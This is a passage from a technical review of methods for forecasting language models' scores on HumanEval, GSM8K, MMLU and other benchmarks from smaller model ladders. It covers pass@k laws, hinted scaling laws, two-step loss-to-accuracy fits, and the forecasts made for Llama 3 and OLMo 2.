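| HumanEval | Code and text | 4.279% | 5.191% (+21%) | 4.402% (+2.9%) |
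| Date Understanding | Code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% (+9.0%) | 0.352% (+1.7%) |
| Emoji Movie | Code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% (−8.7%) | 0.311% (+19%) |

The paper's abstract highlights the 0.05% deviation in the first row. This is a relative error in the average HumanEval pass rate, equal to 0.003 percentage points, and it is partly due to luck. Even with 10,000 samples on every problem, chance alone would typically move the measured average by 0.01 to 0.02 points, several times that error. The other rows are a better guide to the method's accuracy. Fitting each problem separately gave the better forecast in three cases and the worse one in the fourth.

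The largest model also used only about 2.5 times more compute than the next largest, by the 6ND formula. The fitted single curve puts the next largest model's pass rate at about 4.4%, so the forecast had to predict a rise of roughly 1.6 points. The single curve missed by 0.56 points, about a third of that rise. Hu and colleagues write that they can predict the score before training starts, because the fit needs only the smaller models, but they don't describe registering a forecast in advance. Their results are best read as a backtest of a short extrapolation.

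At such low pass rates, lucky guesses matter too. In Emoji Movie, the model has to name a film from a row of emoji, and an answer counts as correct if the film's title appears anywhere in it. Models of every size "solved" the question whose answer is the film *It* about equally often, because their answers used the word "it". Hu and colleagues removed nine of the 50 questions for this reason. Lucky guesses also make PassUntil unsuitable for multiple-choice tests, where they hide small improvements.

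### Tasks that improve faster than the law allows

Even under the ordinary law, performance can appear to rise suddenly. To check whether a task follows the law, Hu and colleagues plotted log(−log(pass rate)) against log N. Under the law, the points should form a straight line. On some tasks, they instead fell more and more steeply as the models grew, a pattern the researchers call accelerated emergence.

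Eight tasks asked a model to infer an odd rule from four examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. Five of them showed the accelerating pattern. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 samples, which left too few points to judge. Each task had only 20 questions, so the shapes of the individual curves are uncertain.

Hu and colleagues show that having to get many steps right, a common explanation for sudden improvement, cannot explain acceleration beyond the ordinary law. If each step follows the law at its own speed, the fast-improving steps soon stop causing failures. The slowest step then limits progress, so the curve on their plot flattens as models grow.

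They suggest instead that a large model may contain several mechanisms, or "circuits", that can solve the same task, and that the best one at each size determines the result. Suppose, as an invented example, that −log(pass rate) is 8 · N^(−0.1) for one mechanism and 12 · N^(−0.8) for another, with N in billions of parameters. The first is better in every model up to 1 billion parameters, where it gives a pass rate of 0.03%. Extending its curve to 10 billion parameters gives a forecast of 0.17%, but the second mechanism is better at that size, and the true pass rate is 15%. Measuring the small models more accurately would not have improved the forecast, because their successes all came from the first mechanism.

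A curve that assumes two mechanisms fitted the data better than the ordinary law, but it has twice as many adjustable constants. Hu and colleagues call their test of the idea superficial and did not look for the mechanisms inside the models.

### Counting many attempts as one

Another way to get a score above zero is to give the model more attempts. A problem with a pass rate of 0.1% adds almost nothing to pass@1, but the model has a 9.5% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts and will almost always solve it in 10,000. In a 2025 study of generative tests, Schaeffer and colleagues examined how well pass@k can be forecast for different values of k. They used Pythia, an open family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and tested several checkpoints (copies saved during training) of each size on a random set of 128 GSM8K problems.

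They aimed to draw a million samples per problem from the checkpoints with the least compute and 32,000 from those with the most. A million samples on each of 128 problems is 128 million answers for one checkpoint. To these results they fitted

−log(pass@k) = E₀(k) + C₀(k) · C^(−α(k))

where C is training compute and E₀, C₀ and α are constants fitted separately for each k. The left-hand side uses the benchmark's average pass@k, so a forecast converts directly into a score. Unlike OpenAI's law, this one has a floor, E₀(k), which limits how high the score can go.

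As the number of attempts k grows, the curve becomes steeper and its plateau disappears. At k = 1, the floor is about 2 and α is 0.12, so ten times more compute divides the part above the floor by only 1.3. The floor falls to almost zero by about k = 100, and α rises to 0.38 at k = 10,000, where ten times more compute divides that part by 2.4. C₀ grows about ten-thousandfold over the same range.

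Taken literally, a floor of 2 at k = 1 means that pass@1 could never exceed e^(−2), or 14%, however much compute a developer used. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, though its training recipe was very different. The fitted floor describes how slowly pass@1 improves among the Pythia models and is weak evidence of where a much larger model would stop improving.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested how far ahead the law could predict by holding out the fully trained 12-billion-parameter model, which used 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP. They fitted the law to checkpoints that used less compute, raising the compute limit step by step. For k = 1 and k = 100, the forecast became reliable once the fit included checkpoints within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. For k = 10,000, the factor had to be about 30. Without those checkpoints, the errors were larger and the fitted constants were unstable. Even the reliable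 forecasts for k = 1 and k = 100 had errors of about 10% in −log(pass@k), which is a large error in the score itself when the pass rate is low.

OpenAI used a similar law to forecast across a 1,000-fold gap in compute. Several differences could explain why its forecast reached further. OpenAI grouped problems by difficulty and dropped the hardest, and Schaeffer and colleagues suggest studying whether such grouping improves forecasts. The Pythia data also mix models that are hard to compare. Training on 300 billion tokens gives the 14-million-parameter model about 21,000 tokens per parameter, but the 12-billion-parameter model only 25. Schaeffer and colleagues excluded checkpoints with extreme overtraining, but this ratio still varies widely among the rest. Most of the remaining checkpoints also come from unfinished runs. Hu and colleagues found that a model does best when its learning rate,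 which sets the size of each training adjustment, finishes its gradual decline exactly when training ends. A checkpoint from the middle of a run is saved before that decline finishes, so it may look weaker than a model whose training was scheduled to end there.

Schaeffer and colleagues addressed the first of these problems with a law that treats parameters (N) and training tokens (D) separately:

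−log(pass@k) = E₀ + N₀ · N^(−β) + D₀ · D^(−γ)

This fit the existing checkpoints more closely, but its forecasts of the largest model were hardly better. They also prove that if a developer always divides compute between parameters and tokens in the best way, the second law turns into the first, with 1/α = 1/β + 1/γ. A model whose compute is badly divided does worse than the compute law predicts. For example, if β and γ are both 0.3, a model with ten times too many parameters and ten times too few tokens for its compute will perform like one with 23% as much compute, divided in the best way. Plotting a ladder against compute alone is therefore misleading if its models stray from the best division in different ways at different sizes.

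A forecast of pass@10,000 also can't replace a forecast of pass@1, which is usually what developers want to know. The two metrics can even rank models differently. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared seven weak models on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very difficult questions written by experts. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The ranking by pass@5 had a τ of 0.62 with the ranking by average accuracy, and the ranking by pass@50 had a τ of only 0.05. On AIME, the rankings by pass@k and average accuracy matched up to 50 attempts.

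### The probability of a reference solution

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried replacing compute with the probability that a model gives to the benchmark's own worked solutions. This is much cheaper than sampling, since the model only has to read each solution once. They averaged the probability over all the problems, called the result G, and fitted

−log(pass@k) = ξ₀(k) + K₀(k) · (−log G)^κ(k)

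On GSM8K, fitting this law to checkpoints with about 100,000 times less compute than the target gave almost the same constants as fitting it to the whole family. The compute law's constants stabilized only when the checkpoints were within a factor of roughly 100 of the target's compute.

Stable constants did not make the forecasts much more accurate, though. The errors of the law based on G were slightly smaller than the compute law's for small k and slightly larger for large k. The law based on G also requires the large model's value of G, which a developer doesn't have before training. The developer would have to forecast G from compute and then convert it into a pass rate, and any error in the forecast of G would carry over into the pass rate.

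The stability may also be specific to GSM8K. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the study on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the exponent κ settled only within about two orders of magnitude. The exponent of the compute law settled within about three, which was better than on GSM8K. The researchers do not know what causes these differences, and they studied only one family of models.

It is also unclear why the probability of one particular solution predicts success so well, when a model can reach the right answer in a great many ways. Schaeffer and colleagues leave this open, and ask whether the relationship would still hold if developers optimized their models to raise that probability.

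### Giving the model part of the solution

A tester can make success more likely instead of drawing a million answers in the hope that one succeeds. Van Adrichem and colleagues do this in their hinted scaling laws, published in November 2026, by giving each model a controlled amount of help, described by a hint level H. At H = 0 the test is the original benchmark, and more help makes it easier. They tested three kinds of hint.

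In truncation, the prompt includes the first part of a worked solution. For the problem about Beth's cookies, a model at H = 0.5 might read that four batches of two dozen make eight dozen, and would have to work out the rest. In masking, the prompt includes the whole solution with words hidden at random. At H = 0.5, half the words are hidden. For both methods, van Adrichem and colleagues removed the final answer from the solution so that the model could not copy it.

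Logit mixing uses a stronger model as a teacher. Before choosing a token, a language model gives each candidate a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The tester adds the teacher's logits, multiplied by H, to those of the model being tested:

mixed logit = model's logit + H × teacher's logit

Suppose the tested model gives a wrong token a logit of 2 and the right one a logit of 1, while the teacher gives them 0 and 3. Without the teacher, the wrong token is more likely. At H = 0.5, the mixed logits are 2 and 2.5, so the right token is more likely. As H grows, the teacher's logits eventually determine the output, and every model gets the same score. For GSM8K, the teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Its prompt contained the worked solution and a request to solve the problem another way.

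Help of this kind reveals differences between models that otherwise seem to fail equally. In the Delphi ladder, GSM8K scores stay at the noise floor until about 10^22 FLOP. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upward scored above 7%. Showing a truncated solution helped much less until the prompt contained most of the solution, and Delphi models below 10^22 FLOP never scored above 12% this way, even when the prompt contained everything except the answer.

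### Reading the curve at zero help

The forecast depends on treating help and compute as interchangeable. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a single S-shaped surface to the results at every model size and hint level. Writing c for the base-10 logarithm of compute, and B and A for the bottom and top of the S-curve, the formula is

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) · σ(β₁c + β₂H + β₃))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the standard S-curve, and F is a minimum score that covers occasional lucky answers. The fit has six constants in all. To forecast a large model's score on the original test, the forecaster enters its compute and sets H to zero.

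Suppose β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 8. Raising H by 0.25 then has the same effect as using ten times more compute. A model trained with 10^20 FLOP and tested at H = 0.75 should score the same as a 10^23 FLOP model with no help, so the small model's score with hints is a forecast of the large model's score without them. The forecaster can work out this equivalence from small models alone, by checking how much extra help a 10^19 FLOP model needs to match a 10^20 FLOP model.

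The method fails if the exchange rate changes as models grow or as the help runs out. In the data, lines of equal accuracy were roughly straight and parallel, as the formula requires. Logit mixing fit best, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points over the whole Delphi surface, compared with 3.1 for masking and 3.3 for truncation. The largest deviations for masking and truncation on Delphi were near the minimum score, which is a problem because the small models score there when H is zero.

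In their main test, the Delphi backtest, van Adrichem and colleagues used models of at most 10^20 FLOP to predict the 10^23 FLOP model's score on 256 GSM8K problems. Logit mixing predicted the true score of 25.9% to within 3 percentage points. The standard S-curve, fitted to the same small models' unhinted scores, was 13 points too low. It was still 12 points too low when the fit included models of up to 10^22 FLOP.

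The standard curve predicted scores that were too high when fitted to only the three smallest models, and too low when fitted to more. All the models below 10^22 FLOP score between 0.5% and 2% without help, so with only three models, small random differences can tilt the curve sharply upward. With more models, the long flat stretch of scores pulls the curve down, and the forecast misses the rise that follows. A developer could not have corrected for both errors by adding a fixed number of points to the forecast.

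Hinting also needs far fewer samples than the other methods. Masking, for instance, used 32 answers per problem at each of ten hint levels and 64 per problem with no hints, or about 100,000 answers per trained model. The Pythia study sampled up to a thousand times as many answers from one checkpoint, on half as many problems.

For other model families, van Adrichem and colleagues mostly averaged two forecasts, one from truncation and one from masking. They tested post-trained Qwen and Gemma models on AIME and HLE, using parameter count in place of compute. Over all the families and benchmarks, hinting reduced the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. In the Qwen2.5 example where the standard curve was off by 88 points, the hinted forecast from the same two models was off by 3. The averaged forecast beat the standard curve in seventeen of nineteen such comparisons.

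Some of this success may come from errors that cancel out. On Delphi, masking alone gave forecasts that were much too low and truncation alone gave forecasts that were much too high once the compute gap exceeded 10. Their average was good, but the errors may not cancel on another benchmark.

### Which hints carry information

Making a test easier does not by itself improve a forecast. As a control, van Adrichem and colleagues randomly replaced the model's answer with the correct one, with probability H. Every model that scores zero without help then scores 30% at H = 0.3, so the help raises these models' scores without distinguishing between them. The resulting forecasts were very poor. Van Adrichem and colleagues also prove that if a model's hinted score depends only on H and its unhinted score, no forecast based on hinted scores can do better than the best forecast based on unhinted ones.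 A useful hint therefore has to draw on abilities that the original score doesn't measure, such as finishing a calculation that someone else has begun.

Extra attempts meet this condition, because models with the same pass@1 can differ in pass@k. Van Adrichem and colleagues therefore tested pass@k as a hint, counting each doubling of k as one unit of H. This hint generally beat the standard curve but did worse than the average of truncation and masking.

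Hints can also show which of two weak models is better, which developers need to know when they compare training recipes on small models. Van Adrichem and colleagues used truncation hints to rank seven models with AIME scores between 0.06% and 0.81%. One hinted answer per problem ranked the models as accurately as about five answers without hints. On HLE, one hinted answer was as accurate as about six without hints.

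### What hinting requires

The Delphi result depended on training several copies of the small models that differed only in their seed, the number that sets random choices in training, such as the parameters' starting values. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained two more copies at each of the seven smallest compute budgets and three at each of two new budgets. With only the original seed at each budget, the logit-mixing forecasts missed by an average of 10.2 points over nine sets of training models. With the extra seeds, the average miss was 3.3 points and the worst was 6.6. The six models at the new budgets used about 2% as much compute as the largest Delphi model, so extra training on this scale is practical for a developer. But published ladders often have only one seed per size, and the method may be much less accurate on those.

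The evidence also comes entirely from backtests. Van Adrichem and colleagues chose their formula after examining data from whole families, including the largest models, and only Delphi was a true ladder, with one training recipe for all its models. They left three of the eight pairings of model family and benchmark out of the main results as uninformative: Qwen3 on AIME, Qwen2.5 on HLE, and Gemma-3 on HLE.

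Logit mixing needs a good teacher with the same token vocabulary as the tested models, and many families have no such teacher outside the family. When van Adrichem and colleagues used the second-largest model in a family as the teacher, the results were less dependable. In Qwen2.5, small models sometimes scored higher than large ones at the same hint level, because their token preferences were weaker and easier for the teacher to override. Rescaling the teacher's logits mostly fixed this and cut the forecast error for the 32-billion-parameter model from 6.4 to 4.8 points, but the team devised the correction after seeing the problem and tried it only on AIME.

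Truncation and masking need a correct worked solution to every problem. GSM8K comes with solutions, but for AIME and HLE, van Adrichem and colleagues had to generate them with much stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. They left out HLE questions for which they could not get a correct solution. A company training the strongest model may have no stronger model to generate solutions. It can still use these methods to forecast scores on problems with human-written solutions, but not on problems that nobody has solved, because the hints are made from solutions.

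## Two-step forecasts of multiple-choice scores

On a multiple-choice test, a tester can measure the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, even when the model ranks a wrong one higher. Weak models therefore give a usable signal without thousands of samples or hints. In a two-step forecast, the forecaster predicts the large model's loss on the correct answers, then converts that loss into a percentage of questions solved. Meta used this method for Llama 3, and the Delphi team uses it for the exam benchmark MMLU as well as for HumanEval and GSM8K, according to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*.

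### The two fits

Multiple-choice tests use two formats. In the ranking format, the prompt contains only the question, and the option whose text has the lowest loss counts as the model's answer. In the letter format, the prompt also lists the options, and the model answers A, B, C or D. Small models do better than chance in the ranking format but score close to chance in the letter format, so forecasters usually use the ranking format.

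In one question from HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. In the correct ending, she gets the dog wet and it runs away again, while in one of the three wrong endings she climbs into a bath tub with the dog. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) divides the model's loss on the correct ending by the ending's length in bytes, which in English is roughly its number of characters. The average over all questions is the task loss, L.

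The loss fit uses the same equation that Hoffmann and colleagues used for ordinary text:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N and D are again parameters and training tokens, and the forecaster estimates the five constants from the small models. If every model in the ladder divides its compute between parameters and tokens in the same way, the forecaster can use compute alone.

The accuracy fit is an S-shaped curve:

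accuracy = g + (t − g) / (1 + e^(s(L − L₀)))

The score is close to chance level (g) when the loss is very high and close to 100% (t) when the loss is very low. L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between g and t, and s controls how steep the curve is there. The forecaster puts the large model's N and D into the loss fit, then puts the resulting L into the accuracy fit.

The accuracy fit needs only pairs of losses and scores, so the forecaster can add unfinished checkpoints or models from outside the ladder. Bhagia and colleagues used 16 finished models for the loss fit and about 1,400 checkpoints for the accuracy fit. They also added an artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy to keep the curve sensible on tests where the small models scored poorly.

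Task loss leaves out the probabilities of the wrong options, but Schaeffer and colleagues showed that accuracy depends on them too. The method therefore assumes that the probabilities of right and wrong options change together in a regular way as models grow.

### How a small error in loss becomes a large error in accuracy

Suppose a developer trains three small models and wants to forecast the multiple-choice score of a fourth, trained with 100 times as much compute as the largest of them. All the numbers in this example are invented.

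| Training compute (FLOP) | Task loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.300 | 25% |
| 10^19 | 1.066 | 28% |
| 10^20 | 0.900 | 39% |
| 10^22 (forecast) | 0.70 | 72% |

The three measured losses fit a curve with a floor of 0.5, and each hundredfold increase in compute halves the loss above that floor. The loss above the floor is 0.8 at 10^18 FLOP and 0.4 at 10^20, so it should be 0.2 at 10^22, giving a total loss of 0.70. If the accuracy fit has g = 25%, t = 100%, s = 10 and L₀ = 0.75, a loss of 0.70 corresponds to an accuracy of 72%.

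Now suppose random variation in training had given the middle model a loss of 1.075 instead of 1.066, a difference of less than 1%. The fitted floor would fall to 0.29, the forecast loss would fall to 0.66, and the forecast accuracy would rise by 7 points to 79%.

The error grows in both steps. Extrapolation turns a difference of 0.009 in a measured loss into one of 0.04 in the forecast loss. The S-curve then turns 0.04 into 7 points because the forecast falls near the curve's steepest part, where the slope is (t − g) × s / 4, or about 1.9 points per 0.01 of loss. On the flat part of the curve, a model with a loss of 1.20 would score 25.8%, and an error of 0.04 would change its score by only 0.3 points. The method is therefore least reliable for models whose scores are improving quickly, which are often the ones a developer most wants to forecast. Van Adrichem and colleagues saw this on GSM8K,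 where the largest Delphi model was close to the steepest point and small errors in predicted loss caused large errors in accuracy.

The accuracy fit itself can also be wrong. In the example, the curve is steepest at a loss of 0.75, which none of the small models reached, so the developer has to infer that point from the curve's lower end. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this kind of fit is sensitive to the starting values and settings of the fitting procedure. If the ladder had stopped at 10^19 FLOP, with scores of 25% and 28%, almost any S-curve would have fitted.

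### Forecasting an average over many tests

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested a version of the method that predicts an average over many benchmarks. They trained 104 models with 0.011 to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text: C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. For all of them, they used loss on held-out C4 text instead of loss on correct answers. They then related it to the average error rate, the share of questions a model gets wrong:

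average error = ε − q · PP^(−γ)

PP is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The constants ε, q and γ come from the fit, and ε is the error rate of a model with very high perplexity. The relationship holds among models trained on the same data, so a developer who changes the data needs a new fit.

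The main target was a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens. Gadre and colleagues fitted the loss curve to five models of at most 0.41 billion parameters, and added a 1.4-billion-parameter model for the error curve. The six models together used about a twentieth of the target's compute, and the target used about 24 times as much compute as the largest of them. The table gives the forecast errors as percentages of the true error rate.

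| Training data | Average of 17 tests | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

ARC-Easy contains the easier questions from the same science exams as ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA also covers elementary science, and LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage. The errors on single tests are very large. If a model got 30% of HellaSwag wrong, a relative error of 80% would put the forecast at either 6% or 54%. Gadre and colleagues call single tests challenging to predict and leave them to future work.

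Averages are easier to predict because a forecast that is too high on one test can offset one that is too low on another. If the errors on 17 tests were independent and typically about 15%, the error on the average would be around 4%. The 0.05% error on RedPajama is far smaller, so it must be partly luck. Leaving out the largest model in the fit, which had 1.4 billion parameters, raised the error on the average from 0.05% to 10.64%.

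Loss was much easier to forecast. A forecast based on the five smallest models came within 0.7% of the target's loss, across a roughly 280-fold compute gap. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in converting loss into test results, so a developer should spend extra compute on that step.

The choice of tests also helped. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 and kept those on which at least one model with 0.154 billion parameters scored 10 points above chance. Like OpenAI's filter for HumanEval problems, this rule uses only the small models' results, but it excludes harder tests that those models can't do. Forecasts were also less reliable for code. For models trained on C4, a dataset of filtered English text, the predictions of loss on code were often far off.

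### Llama 3 on ARC-Challenge

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used the method to forecast the score of a much larger model, Llama 3 405B, on a single test, ARC-Challenge. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Meta fitted the loss using small models it had trained with 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, on the same data mixture as the large model. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) counts 133 of these runs, at ten compute budgets. At each budget, Meta tried several model sizes and kept the one with the lowest loss. It then fitted a straight line to these roughly ten points, relating training compute to the loss on the correct answers.

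For the accuracy fit, Meta added its older Llama 2 models, which were trained on different data with a different tokenizer. Combining the two generations assumes that a given loss corresponds to the same score in both, but it let Meta fit the S-curve to much stronger models. The largest Llama 2 model used about 1/50 of the 405B model's compute, whereas the largest model in the loss fit used about 1/3,800.

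The loss forecast extrapolates across a 3,800-fold gap in compute. That is about three and a half orders of magnitude, although Meta describes the forecast as extrapolating "over four orders of magnitude". The accuracy curve had to extend to only about 50 times the compute of the strongest model in its fit.

According to the report, the forecast "only slightly underestimates" the final score. Meta plots the result but doesn't give the error as a number. It presents the method as a way to predict scores before pretraining begins, but doesn't say that it recorded this forecast beforehand. It also shows the result for only one benchmark, so readers can't tell whether the method worked as well on others.

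ARC-Challenge scores may have been easy to forecast for a model this strong. The 405B model scored 96.9% after post-training. If the pretrained model was also near the top of the S-curve, where the curve is flat, even a sizable error in the predicted loss would have barely changed the forecast.

### Eight tests and the OLMo 2 models

Bhagia and colleagues published their errors for each test, which makes theirs the most informative of the three cases. They predicted the scores of two models from OLMo 2, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI. One has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the other has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion tokens.

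The ladder had four sizes: 190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Bhagia and colleagues trained each size on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter, for a total of 16 models. The whole ladder took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 3.2% of the 7B model's compute and 1.3% of the 13B model's. The 7B target used about 80 times as much compute as the largest ladder model, and the 13B target about 200 times as much. The forecasts also had to extrapolate beyond the ladder's maximum of 200 tokens per parameter, since the 7B model was trained on about 570.

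The first two columns of numbers in the table show how each fit did on its own for the 7B model, as a percentage of the true value. For this test, the accuracy fit took the model's true loss as input. The last two columns give the error of the complete forecast in percentage points.

| Test | Loss fit alone, 7B | Accuracy fit alone, 7B | Complete forecast, 7B | Complete forecast, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
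| MMLU (exam questions) | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 2.0% | 2.3% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 4.3% | 4.7% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA (general common sense) | 11.7% | 1.0% | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 1.3% | 8.2% | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 13.3% | 4.5% | 8.0 | 10.0 |
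| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 7.0% | 7.6% | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The forecasts missed by an average of 3.8 points for the 7B model and 4.2 for the 13B model. On four tests they came within about 2 points, which is impressive given how little compute the ladder used. They were worst on ARC-Challenge, predicting about 51% when the 7B model scored about 62%.

The final forecast can be good even when the two fits behind it are not. On Social IQa, both errors were above 4%, but they partly cancelled and left an error of 2% in the score. On ARC-Challenge, the predicted loss was too high and the accuracy fit gave too low an accuracy for a given loss. Both errors lowered the forecast, so they added up.

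The S-curve was also steeper for some benchmarks than for others. According to the fitted constants, an error of 0.01 in the loss shifts the predicted score by up to 2.3 points on HellaSwag but at most 0.5 on CommonsenseQA. This is why a 12% error in the CommonsenseQA loss had so little effect on the predicted score. The same error would have made the HellaSwag forecast much worse, but HellaSwag's loss was the easiest to predict.

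### Why the science tests went badly

Bhagia and colleagues attribute the poor forecasts mainly to noise. They measured how much loss and accuracy fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints of their largest ladder model. For this analysis they added Winogrande and BoolQ, two tests they had left out of the main results as too noisy. Across the ten tests, fluctuation in the loss correlated at 0.82 with the error of the accuracy fit on the 7B model. Developers can measure this fluctuation before training the large model, so Bhagia and colleagues suggest reporting it with a forecast as a warning.

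The evidence for this warning sign is weaker than the correlation suggests, because most of it comes from Winogrande, which had the noisiest loss and by far the largest error. Without Winogrande, the correlation among the other nine tests falls to about 0.3. Across all ten tests, the correlation between noise in the loss and the error of the complete forecast is also only about 0.3. For example, ARC-Challenge had a less noisy loss than CommonsenseQA but a much worse forecast.

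Small test sets are another source of noise. OpenBookQA has 500 questions, so chance can easily move a score by 2 points. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions in this study, too many for chance to explain a miss of 10 points.

Another possible cause is a poor estimate of the exponent α, which controls how quickly the benefit of extra parameters runs out. The fitted value was between 0.66 and 0.79 on the three worst tests and between 0.20 and 0.45 on the other five. With an exponent of 0.79, going from 1.3 to 7 billion parameters removes about three quarters of the loss that the equation attributes to limited size, leaving little for larger models to gain. A ladder with only four sizes may not be enough to estimate α well. An overestimate would explain why the predicted loss was too high on both ARC tests, but not the poor score forecast on OpenBookQA, where the loss forecast was good.

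Bhagia and colleagues also tried replacing task loss with other measures. Using loss on C4 web text cut the ARC-Challenge error to 0.9 points for the 7B model and 2.5 for the 13B model. Averaged over the eight tests, it did better than task loss, with errors of about 2.0 and 3.5 points. They still recommend task loss for general use because it did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have more than 10,000 questions each, and because web text may have little in common with a new test. Both arguments are reasonable, but a developer without the large models' scores could not have known which measure would work best on which test.

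Bhagia and colleagues also tried a measure that included the probabilities of the wrong options. It predicted accuracy better when they used the large models' true values, but its range was very narrow. On PIQA, which has two options per question, a value of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to a score of 83%. For the 13B model, a 0.6% error in this value became a 2.9% error in the PIQA score, and a 4.7% error on ARC-Challenge became a 19.5% error. The complete forecasts for MMLU were off by 9 and 10 points.

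*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* argues that averaging losses hides useful differences between tokens, and replaces the S-curve with a neural network that takes individual token losses and earlier scores as input. Bhagia and colleagues also tried predicting accuracy from parameters and training tokens in one formula, without using the loss. Their average error rose above 30 points, although Krajewski and colleagues later found that direct forecasts can beat two-step ones.

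When the ladder used only 0.1% of the 7B model's compute, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. For a fixed budget, larger ladder models helped more than longer training. Bhagia and colleagues also applied the full ladder to OLMo 2 32B, across a nearly 600-fold compute gap. The errors grew overall but stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa.

Bhagia and colleagues tested their predictions on models that had already been trained, and compared design choices by how well each predicted those models' scores. So a developer using the method for the first time should expect somewhat larger errors.

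### Choosing an answer and working one out

The method can fail when only the answer format changes. When models had to answer with a letter, the ladder models were too small to do better than chance on tests such as MMLU, so there was no accuracy curve to fit. Bhagia and colleagues followed the two target models through training and found that their scores stayed at chance, then jumped, then rose slowly. The jump came at the same time on every test, after about 70,000 training steps for the 7B model and 20,000 for the 13B model. This suggests that the models were learning to answer with letters, since they are unlikely to have learned the content of every test at once.

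Bhagia and colleagues could forecast letter-format scores only by fitting the curve to checkpoints saved after the jump in the target model's own training. Their MMLU forecasts were then within 0.4 points of the actual scores, but by that point a developer would already have used about half of the 7B model's training compute, or a quarter of the 13B model's.

Mathematics and programming tests demand much more of a model than ranking answers does. To rank answers, a model only has to assign the right text a higher probability than a few wrong ones. It writes no intermediate steps, so it can't go wrong partway through, and it can pick the right option without being able to produce it. A ranking test therefore can't measure the large gain that Cobbe and colleagues' GSM8K model got from writing out its working.

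The successful forecasts are mostly of common sense and knowledge. Some ranking questions do call for reasoning, and Meta lists ARC-Challenge under "Reasoning" in its results, but the ladder did worst on that test. The three studies are good evidence that developers can forecast how well a model recognizes correct answers, but weak evidence that they can forecast how well it solves multi-step problems.

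A model that beats another on multiple-choice questions can still do worse at math and coding. In Meta's comparison of post-trained models, Google's Gemma 2 9B scores higher than Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science benchmark (87.6% to 83.4%). It scores lower on GSM8K, which tests math (76.7% to 84.5%), and on HumanEval, which tests coding (54.3% to 72.6%).

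## Two-step forecasts of code and mathematics scores

When a model has to write a program or a worked solution, there are no answer options whose probabilities can be compared. A two-step forecast then needs another proxy metric, a quantity that improves smoothly with scale and can stand in for the score. Most candidates measure the probability the model assigns to a solution that someone else wrote. They work fairly well for choosing between training recipes, but there is much less evidence that they can forecast a large model's score on HumanEval or GSM8K.

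### Bits per byte

The simplest proxy is the model's loss on a reference solution, expressed in bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the reference solution) / (length of the solution in bytes)

The probability is the chance that the model, given the problem, would write exactly this solution. Each halving of that probability adds one bit. Dividing by the number of bytes makes the comparison fair between models with different tokenizers, because that number is the same for every model. Loss per token is higher on the same text when a tokenizer cuts it into longer pieces, since the model then makes fewer but harder predictions.

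For the HumanEval problem about adding 1 to each number in a list, suppose the reference solution is `return [x + 1 for x in numbers]`, which is 31 bytes long. A model with a 1 in 46,000 chance of writing exactly this line needs 15.5 bits to encode it, or 0.5 bits per byte.

A second model might solve the problem more often but usually write a loop. If it has only a one in a million chance of writing the reference line, it gets 0.64 bits per byte and looks worse than the first model. A worse model can also look almost as good as a better one. A model that gives the plus sign a probability of 40% and a minus sign 60% will usually get the problem wrong. Its result is only 0.04 bits per byte higher than that of a model that is certain of the plus sign, because the one character that matters is averaged with 30 others.

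These errors matter less within a model ladder, where all the models learn from the same data and tend to write in a similar style. Hu and colleagues could therefore use their smaller models to estimate how much to adjust for correct programs that differ from the reference. When models come from different developers, a difference in bits per byte may reflect style as much as ability.

### Picking a recipe and forecasting its score

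Developers often train small models to choose between datasets, and for this they only need to know which dataset will do better. Suppose two datasets would give a large model scores of 12% and 15%. Forecasts of 22% and 25% would each be wrong by 10 points but still lead developers to the better dataset, while forecasts of 14% and 13% would each be wrong by only 2 points but lead them to the worse one.

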